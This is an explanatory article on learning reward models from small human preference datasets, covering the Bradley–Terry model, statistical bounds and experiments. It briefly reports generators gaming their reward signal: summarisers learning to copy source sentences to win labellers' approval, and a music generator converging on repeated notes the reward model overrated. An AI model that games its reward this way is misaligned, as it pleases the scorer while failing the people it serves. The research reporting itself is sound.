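# Learning reward models from small human preference datasets

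## What is a reward model, and what does a human comparison tell it?

A reward model is a function that gives each output of a generative model a single score. Developers fit it to human judgements of which of two outputs is better. The generative model, or generator (many papers call it the policy), may write text, draw pictures or steer a simulated robot. The reward model scores outputs in place of people, who could not judge everything the generator produces.

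The generator produces two outputs for the same prompt, the instruction or question it has to answer. A person compares them and picks one. An optimiser adjusts the reward model until its scores fit the recorded picks as well as they can. Engineers then use the scores to improve the generator, and may repeat the cycle with new outputs.

The third step uses a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied that model to modern neural networks. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better clip. The software learned most of the tasks from these picks without access to the true score. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied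 the method to language models.

### Why people compare instead of scoring

A choice between two outputs carries at most one bit of information, while a rating on a five-point scale could carry more than two. But people use scales differently, so one person's 4 is another's 3. Christiano and colleagues found consistent comparisons much easier to get than consistent scores. Ziegler and colleagues found the same in early trials with text, and on synthetic tasks they found comparisons almost as useful as numerical scores.

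*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which the same experts judged the same paintings by rating and by comparing. It used 150 Chinese paintings in three categories, with five experts assigned to each category. On a measure of agreement from 0 to 1, rankings derived from comparisons reached 0.795 and those derived from ratings reached 0.697. The experts made 45,900 comparisons and 3,750 ratings, but the extra judgements do not explain the advantage of comparisons, which remained when the number of judgements was equalised.

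The comparisons showed which of two paintings was better but not whether either was good, so Zhao and colleagues needed ratings on which the experts agreed to fix the ends of an absolute scale. Ratings can also be a better training signal than comparisons. The *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) describes two image reward models that used the same evaluation criteria and images from the same pool of generators, but one was trained on pairs and the other on scores from 1 to 5. The model trained on scores led to images with finer texture and fewer artefacts.

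Comparisons can also distort judgments. When people see two answers side by side, they can give too much weight to small differences in tone or style, and their choices can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) discusses both effects. Some pairs are also hard to judge. According to *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), a person comparing two pieces of code in a programming language they can't read may fall back on style. The reason to use comparisons is therefore that they make judgments more consistent between people, and this reason is strongest where people have no shared rating scale.

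### From choices to scores

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every output has a hidden quality, its reward r, and that people usually but not always pick the output with the higher reward. For two outputs A and B of the same prompt,

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5. Similarly, the gap between two players' chess ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

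Nobody observes the rewards. The optimiser looks for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable, which amounts to minimising the average of the logistic loss

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose the reward model gives A a reward of 1.2 and B a reward of 0.4. The gap is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so the predicted chance that a person picks A is 69 per cent. If the person picks A, the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. If the person picks B, the loss is −log 0.31 = 1.17.

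The slope of the loss determines how far each label moves the fit. When the model scores A 0.8 above B, the slope has size 0.31 for a vote for A, which widens the gap, and 0.69 for a vote for B, which narrows it. The two effects cancel when 69 per cent of the votes go to A. A single comparison shows which response a person preferred but not by how much, so the model can learn the size of the gap only from how often people choose one way across many similar pairs. With few labels, estimates of the direction are noisy, and estimates of the size are even noisier.

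Some labelling forms also ask how much better one response is, with options such as "A much better" and "A slightly better". Most teams reduce these answers to a plain choice between the two responses before training. Meta added the strength of preference to the loss for its Llama 2 language model but dropped it for Llama 3 because the benefit shrank with scale, according to Lambert's textbook chapter *Reward Modeling*.

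A single careless label can have a large effect on training under this loss. If the rewards differ by 4, the model predicts the choice with 98 per cent confidence, and a label that disagrees has a loss of 4.02, over two hundred times the loss for a label that agrees. Christiano and colleagues reduced this effect by assuming a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random. Every choice then has a predicted probability of at least 5 per cent, so the loss for a single label can't exceed 3.0.

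The formula uses only the gap between two rewards, so adding a constant to all rewards for a prompt doesn't change the predicted probability or the loss. Adding 100 to both rewards in the example gives 101.2 and 100.4, and the gap is still 0.8. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, so if a picture of a dog scores 1.2 and a picture of a castle, made for another prompt, scores 0.9, we can't determine from the comparisons which generator did better on its own prompt. Teams set the zero point by convention. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) shifted their scores so that human-written reference summaries averaged zero. Multiplying the rewards, unlike adding a constant, does change the prediction. Doubling both rewards in the example widens the gap to 1.6 and raises the predicted probability to 0.83.

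The model also makes assumptions about people that are only roughly true. It assumes that an output's appeal doesn't depend on what it is compared with. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) identifies this assumption as the basis for scoring images one at a time. The model also can't represent circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, because it gives each output a single score. In its basic form, it assumes that everyone has the same taste, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) treat as a central difficulty in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. If half of the labellers firmly prefer A and the other half firmly prefer B, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is zero, the same as if all the labellers were indifferent.

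### The network that computes the score

A reward model usually starts as a network already trained on a large body of text or images. Engineers replace the layer that predicts the next word with a linear head, a set of weights that turns the network's internal summary of the prompt and output into one number. For a language model, the summary is normally the internal state at the last token (a word or part of a word). That state is a list of 768 numbers in the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and 4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, according to Liu and colleagues. If the pretrained part stays fixed and only the head is trained, training is a logistic regression on the difference between the two outputs' lists. More often, training adjusts the entire network, and Lambert says the common practice is to make only one pass over the data, to avoid overfitting.

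Image reward models are built the same way. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) attaches one linear head to a 27-billion-parameter network that takes both text and images as input.

Some reward models take in two images and can only judge them relative to each other. Others give their judgment as text, which tends to limit them to a yes or no or a coarse scale. A model that gives each output a separate scalar score can rank a hundred candidates with little compute.

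### Putting the score to use

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which doesn't change the generator. The generator draws n outputs for a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. Increasing n makes the selection stronger and moves the outputs further from what the generator would normally produce.

The standard measure of that movement is the KL divergence. It is the average, over outputs drawn from the new distribution, of the logarithm of each output's probability under the new distribution divided by its probability under the old. It is zero when the distributions are identical. For best-of-n, many papers quote the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 1.84 for n = 16. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this formula, which others had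 assumed was exact, is an upper bound. In their counterexample, a generator has two equally likely outputs, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close to exact for long texts, where the same output hardly ever comes up twice, as long as n is not too large.

Reinforcement learning changes the generator itself. The generator produces an output, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the generator so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Nearly all such training subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the original generator:

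R = r(output) − β · log(new probability of the output / original probability).

The penalty's average over outputs is β times the KL divergence, so a larger β keeps the generator closer to its starting point. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty stops the generator from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on. Keeping outputs similar matters most when labels are few, because optimising hard for an imperfect score leads to over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls.

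### How small is a small dataset?

Published datasets of comparisons vary in size by several orders of magnitude. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, made in under an hour. Arena, a website where visitors see the outputs of two models and vote for one, had recorded more than 82 million votes by late June 2026. Ban and colleagues trained their image reward model on about 5 million pairs from Arena. When they tested the effect of dataset size, their smallest set had 10,000 pairs. Academic studies with volunteers are far smaller. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), on how chatbots should use what they remember about a person, had 821 usable judgements from 87 participants.

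| Human judgements | Task | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 700 | Simulated robot movement | Christiano and colleagues |
| 821 | Chatbot answers that draw on memory | *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* |
| 5,000 | Continuing a text in a given style | Ziegler and colleagues |
| 5,500 | Atari games | Christiano and colleagues |
| 60,000 | Summarising articles and posts | Ziegler and colleagues |
| 64,832 | Summarising Reddit posts | Stiennon and colleagues |
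| About 5 million | Images from text prompts | Ban and colleagues |

By the standards of 2026, a "small" dataset has from a few dozen to a few thousand comparisons. These counts use different units. Each judgement that Ziegler and colleagues collected was a choice of the best of four texts, which gives more information than a choice between two. A labeller who ranks nine answers to one prompt produces 36 pairs, but the pairs overlap heavily and provide much less information than 36 separate ones. Lambert notes that shuffling such pairs into a dataset as if they were unrelated makes the reward model overfit.

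### Why labels are scarce

Human comparisons used to be cheap to collect. In 2017, contractors needed three to five seconds to compare each pair of video clips, and Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Comparing two long answers to a medical or legal question takes minutes. At two minutes a pair, 5,000 labels would take about 167 hours, and most people qualified to judge the answers earn more than the minimum wage.

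Companies that buy comparisons from specialist vendors pay more. In *Preference Data*, Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000, delivered over six weeks, as one of the smaller ones, and says that buyers must book work in mathematics or programming weeks ahead. Labels are most useful when they concern outputs from the current generator or a closely related one, so a team that has improved its generator has reason to buy again.

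Expert time can limit the size of a preference dataset before money does. In the painting study, each expert compared 612 pairs of paintings on five criteria, for a total of 3,060 comparisons. Zhao and colleagues used only half of the possible pairs among 50 paintings because judging them all would have taken too much of the experts' time.

Preference data is scarcest when a reward model has to learn one person's taste. A company can hire more labellers to learn what people like on average, but only the individual can supply labels for their own taste. The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gave about nine usable judgements each, and the ten who came back three days later repeated their earlier choices only 68 per cent of the time.

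## How many comparisons does statistical theory require?

A comparison is most informative when its outcome is hardest to predict. If 99 people in 100 prefer the first answer, one more vote adds almost no information. Statisticians have formalized this idea and used it to work out how the number of labels must grow as the reward function becomes more complicated.

### The information in one comparison

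Fisher information measures how much a label can reveal about an unknown number. It is the average squared slope of the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label) as that number changes. Here the unknown number is the gap between the rewards of A and B, and p is the chance that a person picks A. The slope is 1 − p if the person picks A and −p if the person picks B, so the average squared slope is

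p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

An evenly matched pair gives 0.25 per label. A pair on which 90 per cent of people agree gives 0.09.

The information in independent labels adds up, and the standard error of the best estimate is about one divided by the square root of the total. A hundred comparisons of one evenly matched pair give 25 units of information and a standard error of 1/√25 = 0.2. The 95 per cent interval for the gap runs from about −0.4 to 0.4, so A's true chance of winning could be anywhere from 40 to 60 per cent. Halving the standard error takes 400 comparisons.

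It takes fewer labels to learn which output is better than to learn by how much, unless the two are close. If 69 per cent of people prefer A, a majority vote among 17 of them picks A about 95 per cent of the time. If only 55 per cent prefer A, the vote needs about 270 people to be as accurate. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proved that for any method, the number of labels needed to identify the better output grows at least in proportion to one over the square of the gap between the two. When 55 per cent prefer A, any method needs at least about 81 labels to keep the risk of error to 5 per cent.

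These figures assume that labellers notice whatever makes one output better. Xing drops that assumption and multiplies the gap by an attention factor a, which is small when a difference is hard to spot, such as a subtle factual error in a fluent answer. The information per label becomes a²p(1 − p). With a = 0.1, this is at most 0.0025 units, reached at an even split, where the same precision takes a hundred times as many labels. If a is unknown, only the product of attention and gap can be estimated from the labels. A 50–50 split may then mean that the outputs are equally good or that labellers missed the difference, and collecting more labels of the same kind won't show which.

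### From one gap to thousands of features

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, derived the minimax error, the smallest worst-case error any method can achieve, for estimating the unknown qualities of d items from n comparisons. Apart from constants, the squared error is d/n, and the maximum-likelihood fit described earlier attains it. Numerical ratings give the same rate, so the choice between ratings and comparisons depends on how noisy each kind of judgement is, not on the number of items or labels.

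The choice of pairs also matters. Suppose people compare eleven similar outputs in a chain, the first with the second, the second with the third and so on, with 100 comparisons for each of the ten links. The gap between neighbours has a standard error of 0.2, but errors accumulate along the chain, so the gap between the two ends has a standard error of 0.63. Spreading the same 1,000 comparisons evenly over all 55 possible pairs gives every gap a standard error of 0.2.

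A reward model has to score outputs that nobody has compared, so it can't keep a separate number for each one. The simplest version that generalises is the linear head on a frozen network, with one weight for each of the d numbers, or features, that the network computes. A comparison then gives information about the weights only in the direction in which the two outputs' features differ. Adding up these contributions gives an information matrix, and inverting it gives the uncertainty of the weights. If most choices are nearly even, the average squared error of the predicted gaps, over the pairs in the dataset, comes to about

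4d/n.

With d = 1 and n = 100, this is 0.04, the square of the 0.2 found above. With d = 4,096, the number of features in a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, reducing the typical error in the gap to 0.5 takes about 65,000 comparisons.

The number of labels needed grows with the number of features, d, because each feature has its own weight to estimate and each label gives at most one bit of information about all the weights together. If there are no more comparisons than features, and the comparisons' feature differences are linearly independent, some set of weights fits every label perfectly, even if the labels are random.

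Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved a bound of this form for linear rewards. With probability 1 − δ, the error (not squared) is at most a constant times

√((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)),

where γ is the smallest value of p(1 − p) that the permitted rewards allow. The rewards must have a limit, because if every labeller picks A, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap widens. The limit has a strong effect on the guarantee. If gaps can reach 4, γ is 0.018 instead of 0.25, and the bound on the squared error is 200 times larger. The bound therefore shows how the need for labels scales, but it is a poor guide to how many to buy.

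### When only a few features matter

People may judge an answer by a handful of properties even if the network computes thousands. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, assumed that only k of the d weights differ from zero, without assuming that anyone knows which. The minimax squared error then falls from d/n to

(k/n) log(d/k).

The logarithm arises because the right k features must be found among all possible sets of k. With d = 4,096 and k = 20, k log(d/k) is 20 × log(204.8), or about 106, so the rate is about 38 times lower than when all 4,096 weights can be nonzero.

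Both rates leave out constants, so 106 labels may not be enough. The constant in Yao and colleagues' upper bound is about 1,280 with the values they give for one Bradley–Terry example. The method that attains the rate is also impractical, because it tries all of the roughly 10⁵⁴ sets of 20 features. The practical substitute adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, which drives many weights to exactly zero. It achieves (k/n) log d, nearly the best rate, if the relevant features are not close to being combinations of the others. Without that condition, the guarantee weakens to the square root of that quantity.

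Yao and colleagues tested the penalty on two public preference datasets: rm-static, which has 76,300 labelled pairs of chatbot answers, and SHP, whose labels come from votes on Reddit. They froze Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model with 2,048 features, and trained only the linear head on 800 to 3,200 comparisons. The penalty raised accuracy on unseen pairs by at least 3 per cent. When they trained the whole network and penalised only the last layer, the best setting raised accuracy by 0.9 per cent.

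The gain with a frozen network is useful at these sizes, but it is weak evidence that preferences depend on few features. The baseline had no penalty, and other ways of shrinking the weights might have helped too. On rm-static, the head kept about 4.5 per cent of its weights (roughly 90 features) with 800 comparisons and 7.5 per cent (roughly 150) with 3,200. A fixed small set of relevant features would not obviously produce that growth, although the penalty also became weaker as the data increased.

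### A good fit can still choose a bad output

The d/n rate describes the average error over the pairs that people compared. A mistake about a rare kind of output barely changes that average, but optimisation can push the generator towards that kind of output. Zhu and colleagues constructed a case with four possible outputs in which this happens however large the dataset is. The true reward in their case is a weighted sum of two features, with a weight of −1 on feature 1 and 0.1 on feature 2.

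| Output | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| B | 1 | 0 | −1.0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

Labellers compare A with B n − 1 times and B with C once. A and B differ only in feature 2, so the fitted weight of feature 1 depends only on the single label for B and C. C is better than B, but under the Bradley–Terry model the labeller has a 27 per cent chance of choosing B. If that happens, the fitted weight of feature 1 is positive and the highest-scoring output is A or B, both of which are at least 1.0 worse than D. More comparisons of A with B would not correct the mistake. Zhu and colleagues proved that a generator that always gives the top-scoring output loses at least 0.1 on average for every n above 1.

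Their remedy is pessimism, which assigns each output the lowest reward still consistent with the labels instead of the most likely one. In the example, the weight of feature 1 stays uncertain as n grows, which lowers the rewards assigned to A and B, while the estimate of feature 2's weight becomes precise. The loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. For a general linear reward, it shrinks with √(d/n), and no method can improve on that order.

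The guarantee requires coverage, meaning that the comparisons must provide information about the features of the best outputs relative to some reference output. They need not cover every bad output, because pessimism keeps the generator away from outputs it has no data on. If the data doesn't cover the best outputs, the generator will avoid those too. Choosing which pairs labellers compare can fill such gaps, for example through D-optimal selection, which maximises the determinant of the information matrix.

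The lowest reward consistent with the data is hard to compute for a large neural network, so Zhu and colleagues point to the KL penalty as a practical substitute. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) later proved that, with this penalty, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) needs only the plain fitted reward, provided the data cover the best generator's outputs. The number of comparisons needed to come within ε of the best penalised score then grows only as 1/ε, compared with 1/ε² in theory without the penalty.

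The two results are consistent because they concern different generators. In the four-output example, the generator stops producing D entirely after one misleading label. Under a KL penalty of strength β, with rewards between 0 and 1, the best generator can change the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^(1/β). That factor is 7.4 for β = 0.5 and about 22,000 for β = 0.1. Wu and colleagues' bound for labels collected during training contains the same factor, so the penalty gives strong protection only when β is large.

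Coverage also helps explain results on real data. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, measured coverage with a quantity called connectivity. Connectivity is low if two reward functions can nearly agree on the training pairs and still disagree on the test outputs. They trained four linear heads on frozen features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with 10,000 pairs from a different dataset, and tested them on pairs from UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset. A separate reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, labeled the test pairs.

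| Training data | Average reward gap | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

With the number of labels held constant, accuracy varied by eight percentage points depending on the source of the pairs. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF concentrate on safety, while the test mostly covers other subjects. Four datasets can't isolate the cause, and ranking them by connectivity puts the bottom two in the wrong order, but the comparison shows that a label count means little without knowing what the labels cover. The accuracies also show that the worst-case theory is conservative. The model has 4,096 features, so 4d/n would put the typical error in the gap above 1 at this sample size, yet the head ranked four in five pairs correctly.

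### Deep networks and clear preferences

A linear reward may be too simple for what people want. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, assumed only that the true reward is a smooth function of d inputs and that the data cover all the alternatives. They bounded the regret, the average reward lost by choosing the output that the fitted network scores highest. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound shrinks as

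n^(−s / [(d + 2s)(3 − 2α)]),

where s measures how smooth the reward is and α, between 0 and 1, how clear people's preferences are.

A margin condition formalizes this clarity by limiting how often the best output is nearly tied with another. For every small t, the share of prompts on which the best output's chance of winning is below ½ + t must be at most a constant times t^(α/(1 − α)). Halving t halves the permitted share when α = 0.5 but divides it by 512 when α = 0.9, which makes near-ties very rare. Clear preferences help because choosing the best output requires only the right order, and moderate errors don't change the order of two rewards that are far apart.

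In a simulation with ten inputs and 16,384 training comparisons, Luo and colleagues replaced between 10 and 80 per cent of the choice probabilities with values between 0.4 and 0.6. Regret rose and became more variable as the share of these near-ties grew. Pukdee and colleagues found a related effect on artificial data when they kept the order of the outputs but spaced the rewards evenly, which removed the smallest gaps. The even spacing improved accuracy when there were few comparisons, but the advantage faded as the data grew.

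The guarantee has no practical use for language models. With s = 1 and d = 10, the exponent without the margin condition is −1/36, so halving the bound takes 2³⁶ (about 69 billion) times as many comparisons. With the clearest preferences, the factor is still 2¹², or 4,096. With thousands of inputs, the factors are too large to be meaningful. Smoothness alone is too weak an assumption to explain why a few thousand labels work, so the problem must have some further structure that explains it.

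### When the Bradley–Terry model is false

All these rates measure the distance to a true reward, but no such reward exists if people's choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. Pukdee and colleagues proved that in that case the fit converges to the Bradley–Terry model whose predicted choices are closest to the real ones in average KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. A different selection of pairs can therefore produce a different reward from the same people.

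They checked this with two artificial populations, one that followed the model and one that did not. Both were built to have the same closest reward, and both fits approached it as the sample grew from 128 to 131,072 comparisons. The average error in predicted choice probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the first population, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 for the second. Much of the second population's remaining error comes from the model, so more labels can't remove it.

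The closest reward can even put two outputs in the wrong order. In an example by Xing, people prefer A to both B and C by 60 to 40, and B to C by 88 to 12. With equal numbers of comparisons, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives A about 0.98, B about 1.11 and C zero. B ranks first because its large win over C raises its score by more than its narrow loss to A lowers it. Uneven attention could produce such votes if C's flaw is obvious beside B but A's advantages are harder to see.

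Xing also looked for preferences of this kind in 15,001 votes on 32 language models from Chatbot Arena, the earlier name of Arena. Patterns that no single score per model can represent made up 4.2 per cent of the variation in the votes, against 2.5 per cent expected from chance (p = 0.008). After a correction for chance, the best set of scores lost only about 0.0013 bits per vote. Estimating 31 free scores from 1,000 votes would lose about 0.022 bits per vote from sampling error alone, so with few labels, too little data worsens predictions far more than the wrong model does. However, pooling votes across voters and prompts can itself create circular patterns, and it may also hide larger departures from single scores on individual prompts.

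Pooling raises a further problem because labellers differ. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the fitted score depends on how the developers sampled and weighted the comparisons, and isn't a neutral summary of human preference. Single comparisons also can't reveal the labellers' mix of tastes. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), identifying that mix requires rankings of three or more outputs.

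A developer can sometimes use how the data were produced to predict whether the Bradley–Terry model will fit. Pukdee and colleagues proved that the model holds if, for each prompt, the preferred and rejected outputs come from two independent sources. Pairs made by editing a bad answer into a good one break that independence, so there is more reason to doubt that the model fits them.

### What changes when the whole network is trained

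The linear theory describes a frozen network with a new head. Fine-tuning violates its first assumption, because the features change while the optimiser fits the reward. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this and give a bound for non-linear rewards, but it contains a term that depends on the curvature of the reward function and doesn't shrink as n grows. They leave open how to remove it.

It also becomes unclear what d is. If d were the number of trainable parameters, a model with a billion parameters would need billions of comparisons, but in practice thousands are useful. The lower bound by Yao and colleagues depends on the number of independent directions in which the compared outputs differ, which can be far smaller than the number of parameters. Zhu and colleagues likewise expect the features of meaningful text to occupy only a small part of the available space. The error bound for choosing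 among M fixed candidate reward functions grows only with the square root of log M, however many parameters each candidate has.

Two more assumptions fail in practice. The theory treats labels as independent, but pairs taken from one ranking share responses, and a labeller tends to repeat the same errors. It also takes the data's coverage as given, but the generator's outputs change during optimisation, so comparisons that covered them at the start may not do so later.

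In *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) call linear reward a strong assumption and most classical bounds too loose for deep networks. They instead represent outputs as points in a graph, with links both for human comparisons and for similarities that the language model has already learned. A label on one pair therefore also informs the scores of similar outputs. The theory led them to collect comparisons between answers that share an opening and then branch like a tree. Across three language tasks, language models trained with such data won an average of 65 per cent of contests against the baselines. This result supports the method, but the links stand for correlations that nobody can read directly from a trained model. A developer therefore still can't use the theory to calculate how many comparisons to collect.

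## How is small-data reward learning tested on generative models?

Researchers use experiments to find out how many comparisons a deep network needs. They fit reward models to datasets of several sizes, optimise a generator against each model and judge the outputs. The experiments differ mainly in where the labels and the final judgement come from. Some researchers use people for both. Others use a known scoring function in place of a person, or train a small "proxy" reward model on labels from a larger "gold" reward model, which was itself fitted to human choices.

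### A known score posing as a person

The experimenters start with a function that can score any output. The generator produces several outputs for each prompt, and a program records the highest-scoring one as the labeller's choice. The experimenters fit a reward model to the choices alone and optimise the generator against it. They then use the original function to measure how much the generator has improved.

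In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues ran this test before using human labellers. Their generator, the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, continued short excerpts from books. They trained a classifier to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones, and the mock labeller always chose the continuation that the classifier scored as most positive. For comparison, they also optimised the generator directly on the classifier's score. With 20,000 to 60,000 queries to the mock labeller, the generator did nearly as well as it did with direct optimisation. They used five random seeds.

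When the reward r is known, the experimenters can also estimate the best attainable result. Under a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal generator produces each output with a probability proportional to

original probability × e^(r/β).

Ziegler and colleagues estimated the ideal generator's average reward by drawing many continuations from the original generator and reweighting them by e^(r/β). After training on 2 million continuations, the amount used in their main experiments, their own generators fell well short of this ideal. Longer training closed most of the gap, so much of the shortfall came from the reinforcement learning. With human labels, the true reward r is unknown, so it is hard to tell a weak reward model from weak optimisation.

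The mock labeller never contradicted itself, and its standard for happy text came from product reviews. When people later compared outputs, they preferred a generator trained on 5,000 human choices to the one trained on the classifier's score for 77 per cent of the excerpts. Tests against a known score can therefore show that the fitting and optimisation work, and how many noiseless labels they need to recover that score, but not how many labels people would have to give to convey what they want.

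### People as labellers and judges

In a human test, workers choose between new outputs from the tuned generator and a competing one, shown in random order. The tuned generator's win rate is the share of comparisons in which workers choose its output.

Ziegler and colleagues ran this test with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 and labellers from the company Scale AI. The labellers saw an excerpt with four continuations and picked the most "positive and happy" one or, in a separate task, the most "vividly descriptive" one. In the final evaluation, three labellers judged each of 1,024 new excerpts, and the majority vote decided which generator won. The table gives the share of excerpts on which the first generator won.

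| Contest | Sentiment | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 labels against the untuned generator | 88% | 86% |
| 5,000 labels against the generator trained on the classifier | 77% | not tested |
| 5,000 labels against 20,000 labels | 48% | 47% |
| 5,000 labels collected before training against 5,000 collected during it | 50% | 48% |

With 1,024 excerpts, sampling error is about ±3 percentage points, so 15,000 further labels made little difference, if any. Results got worse below 5,000 labels, but the location of the threshold is unclear. The description run with 2,500 labels did badly, which Ziegler and colleagues attributed to chance in the reinforcement learning. They left error bars off their graph because they had no estimate of the variation between training runs, which they considered the largest source of uncertainty.

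The 5,000 human labels were used for a much easier goal than the 20,000 to 60,000 mock labels, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The human labels were used to beat an untuned generator, and the mock labels to match a generator with direct access to the reward.

The method worked less well for summarisation. Ziegler and colleagues collected up to 60,000 labels during training for each of two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and summarising news articles. The tuned generator beat the untuned one on 96 per cent of posts and 91 per cent of articles. It also beat human-written summaries on 96 per cent of posts and 84 per cent of articles, which made the team suspicious. The generator had learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71 per cent of the time for posts and 98 per cent for articles, although it also learned to skip greetings and other preamble. A trivial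 program that copied the first three sentences of each text beat the generator on 55 per cent of posts and 60 per cent of articles.

Copying has an advantage in accuracy, because copied sentences are usually true. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries from each task and found 26 and 29 of them accurate, against 8 and 19 for a generator trained on human-written summaries. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, and a labeller in a hurry can check for copied sentences much faster than for factual errors. The labellers' habits therefore shaped the reward model, and labellers from the same workforce then approved of the result. Ziegler and colleagues called this way of testing "perilous", since a high win rate shows only that the generator has learned to please those labellers.

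More labels didn't produce a clear trend either. On Reddit posts, the generator with 60,000 labels beat the one with 15,000 in 79 per cent of comparisons but lost to the one with 30,000, winning only 40 per cent. On news, the 60,000-label generator beat the 30,000-label one and narrowly lost to the 15,000-label one. This order is hard to explain by dataset size but could easily come from variation between runs. The team thought label quality had limited them more than quantity.

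Published label counts also leave out some of the human work. Scale AI mixed in test questions with agreed answers and dropped workers who did badly on them. Ziegler and colleagues didn't count the answers to those questions or the discarded work, and they warned that in a short training run this overhead can be larger than the reported label count. A study that reports a few hundred labels from hired workers may have needed many more judgements to find reliable workers.

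### One listener and 7,400 ratings

*GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* describes the writer Gwern Branwen's attempt to teach GPT-2 his taste in music using code that Ziegler and colleagues had released. The generator was a small GPT-2 that he had already trained on folk tunes in ABC notation, which writes music as text. He compared tunes in pairs, listening to about ten seconds of each and picking the better one, then retrained the reward model and the generator and rated the new output. Between November 2019 and January 2020 he completed about 23 rounds and 7,429 ratings, a slight overcount because he entered each tie as two opposite choices. The listening took more than 40 hours.

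In a final blind test, Branwen preferred the tuned generator's tunes in 93 of 210 pairs (44 per cent, although he reported 46). The 95 per cent interval runs from about 38 to 51 per cent, so the tuning either did nothing or made the tunes slightly worse. The two generators also used different sampling settings, which could have shifted the result slightly.

Branwen mainly blamed the reward model, which he thought had too few ratings to learn from. His pairs made learning harder because they consisted of unrelated tunes, which differ in almost everything, so one choice gives little evidence about which difference mattered. Ziegler and colleagues compared continuations of the same excerpt, so each choice depended on fewer differences. Qiu and colleagues later saw gains from using answers that share an opening, which fits this explanation.

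He also suspected that the reward model may have learned to spot faulty notation instead of good music, because most of the 25,508 ratings in the final dataset came from automatically rejecting broken or badly repetitive tunes. His training settings may have been a problem too, since he hadn't searched systematically for good ones. Run after run ended with the generator repeating a note or short phrase that the reward model scored highly. Each time, he added such tunes to the ratings as losers, and the next run produced another high-scoring repetition.

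A win rate measures the whole process from labels to finished output, so the blind test couldn't show Branwen which step had failed. Best-of-n sampling would have helped to identify it. If the reward model could pick better tunes from the untuned generator's output, the fault would have been in the reinforcement learning. The experiment is a warning against assuming that 5,000 labels are enough for good music because they were enough for happy sentences, but it is weak evidence about how many labels music would need.

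### A gold reward model that labels data for a proxy

Human judgments are too expensive to collect again for every dataset size, network and training method. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore replaced human labellers with a fixed "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters and had been trained on human comparisons. The experiments started from GPT-3 models that had already learned to follow instructions from human examples. The generator, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, wrote two answers to each prompt. The gold model scored both, and the higher-scoring answer counted as preferred.

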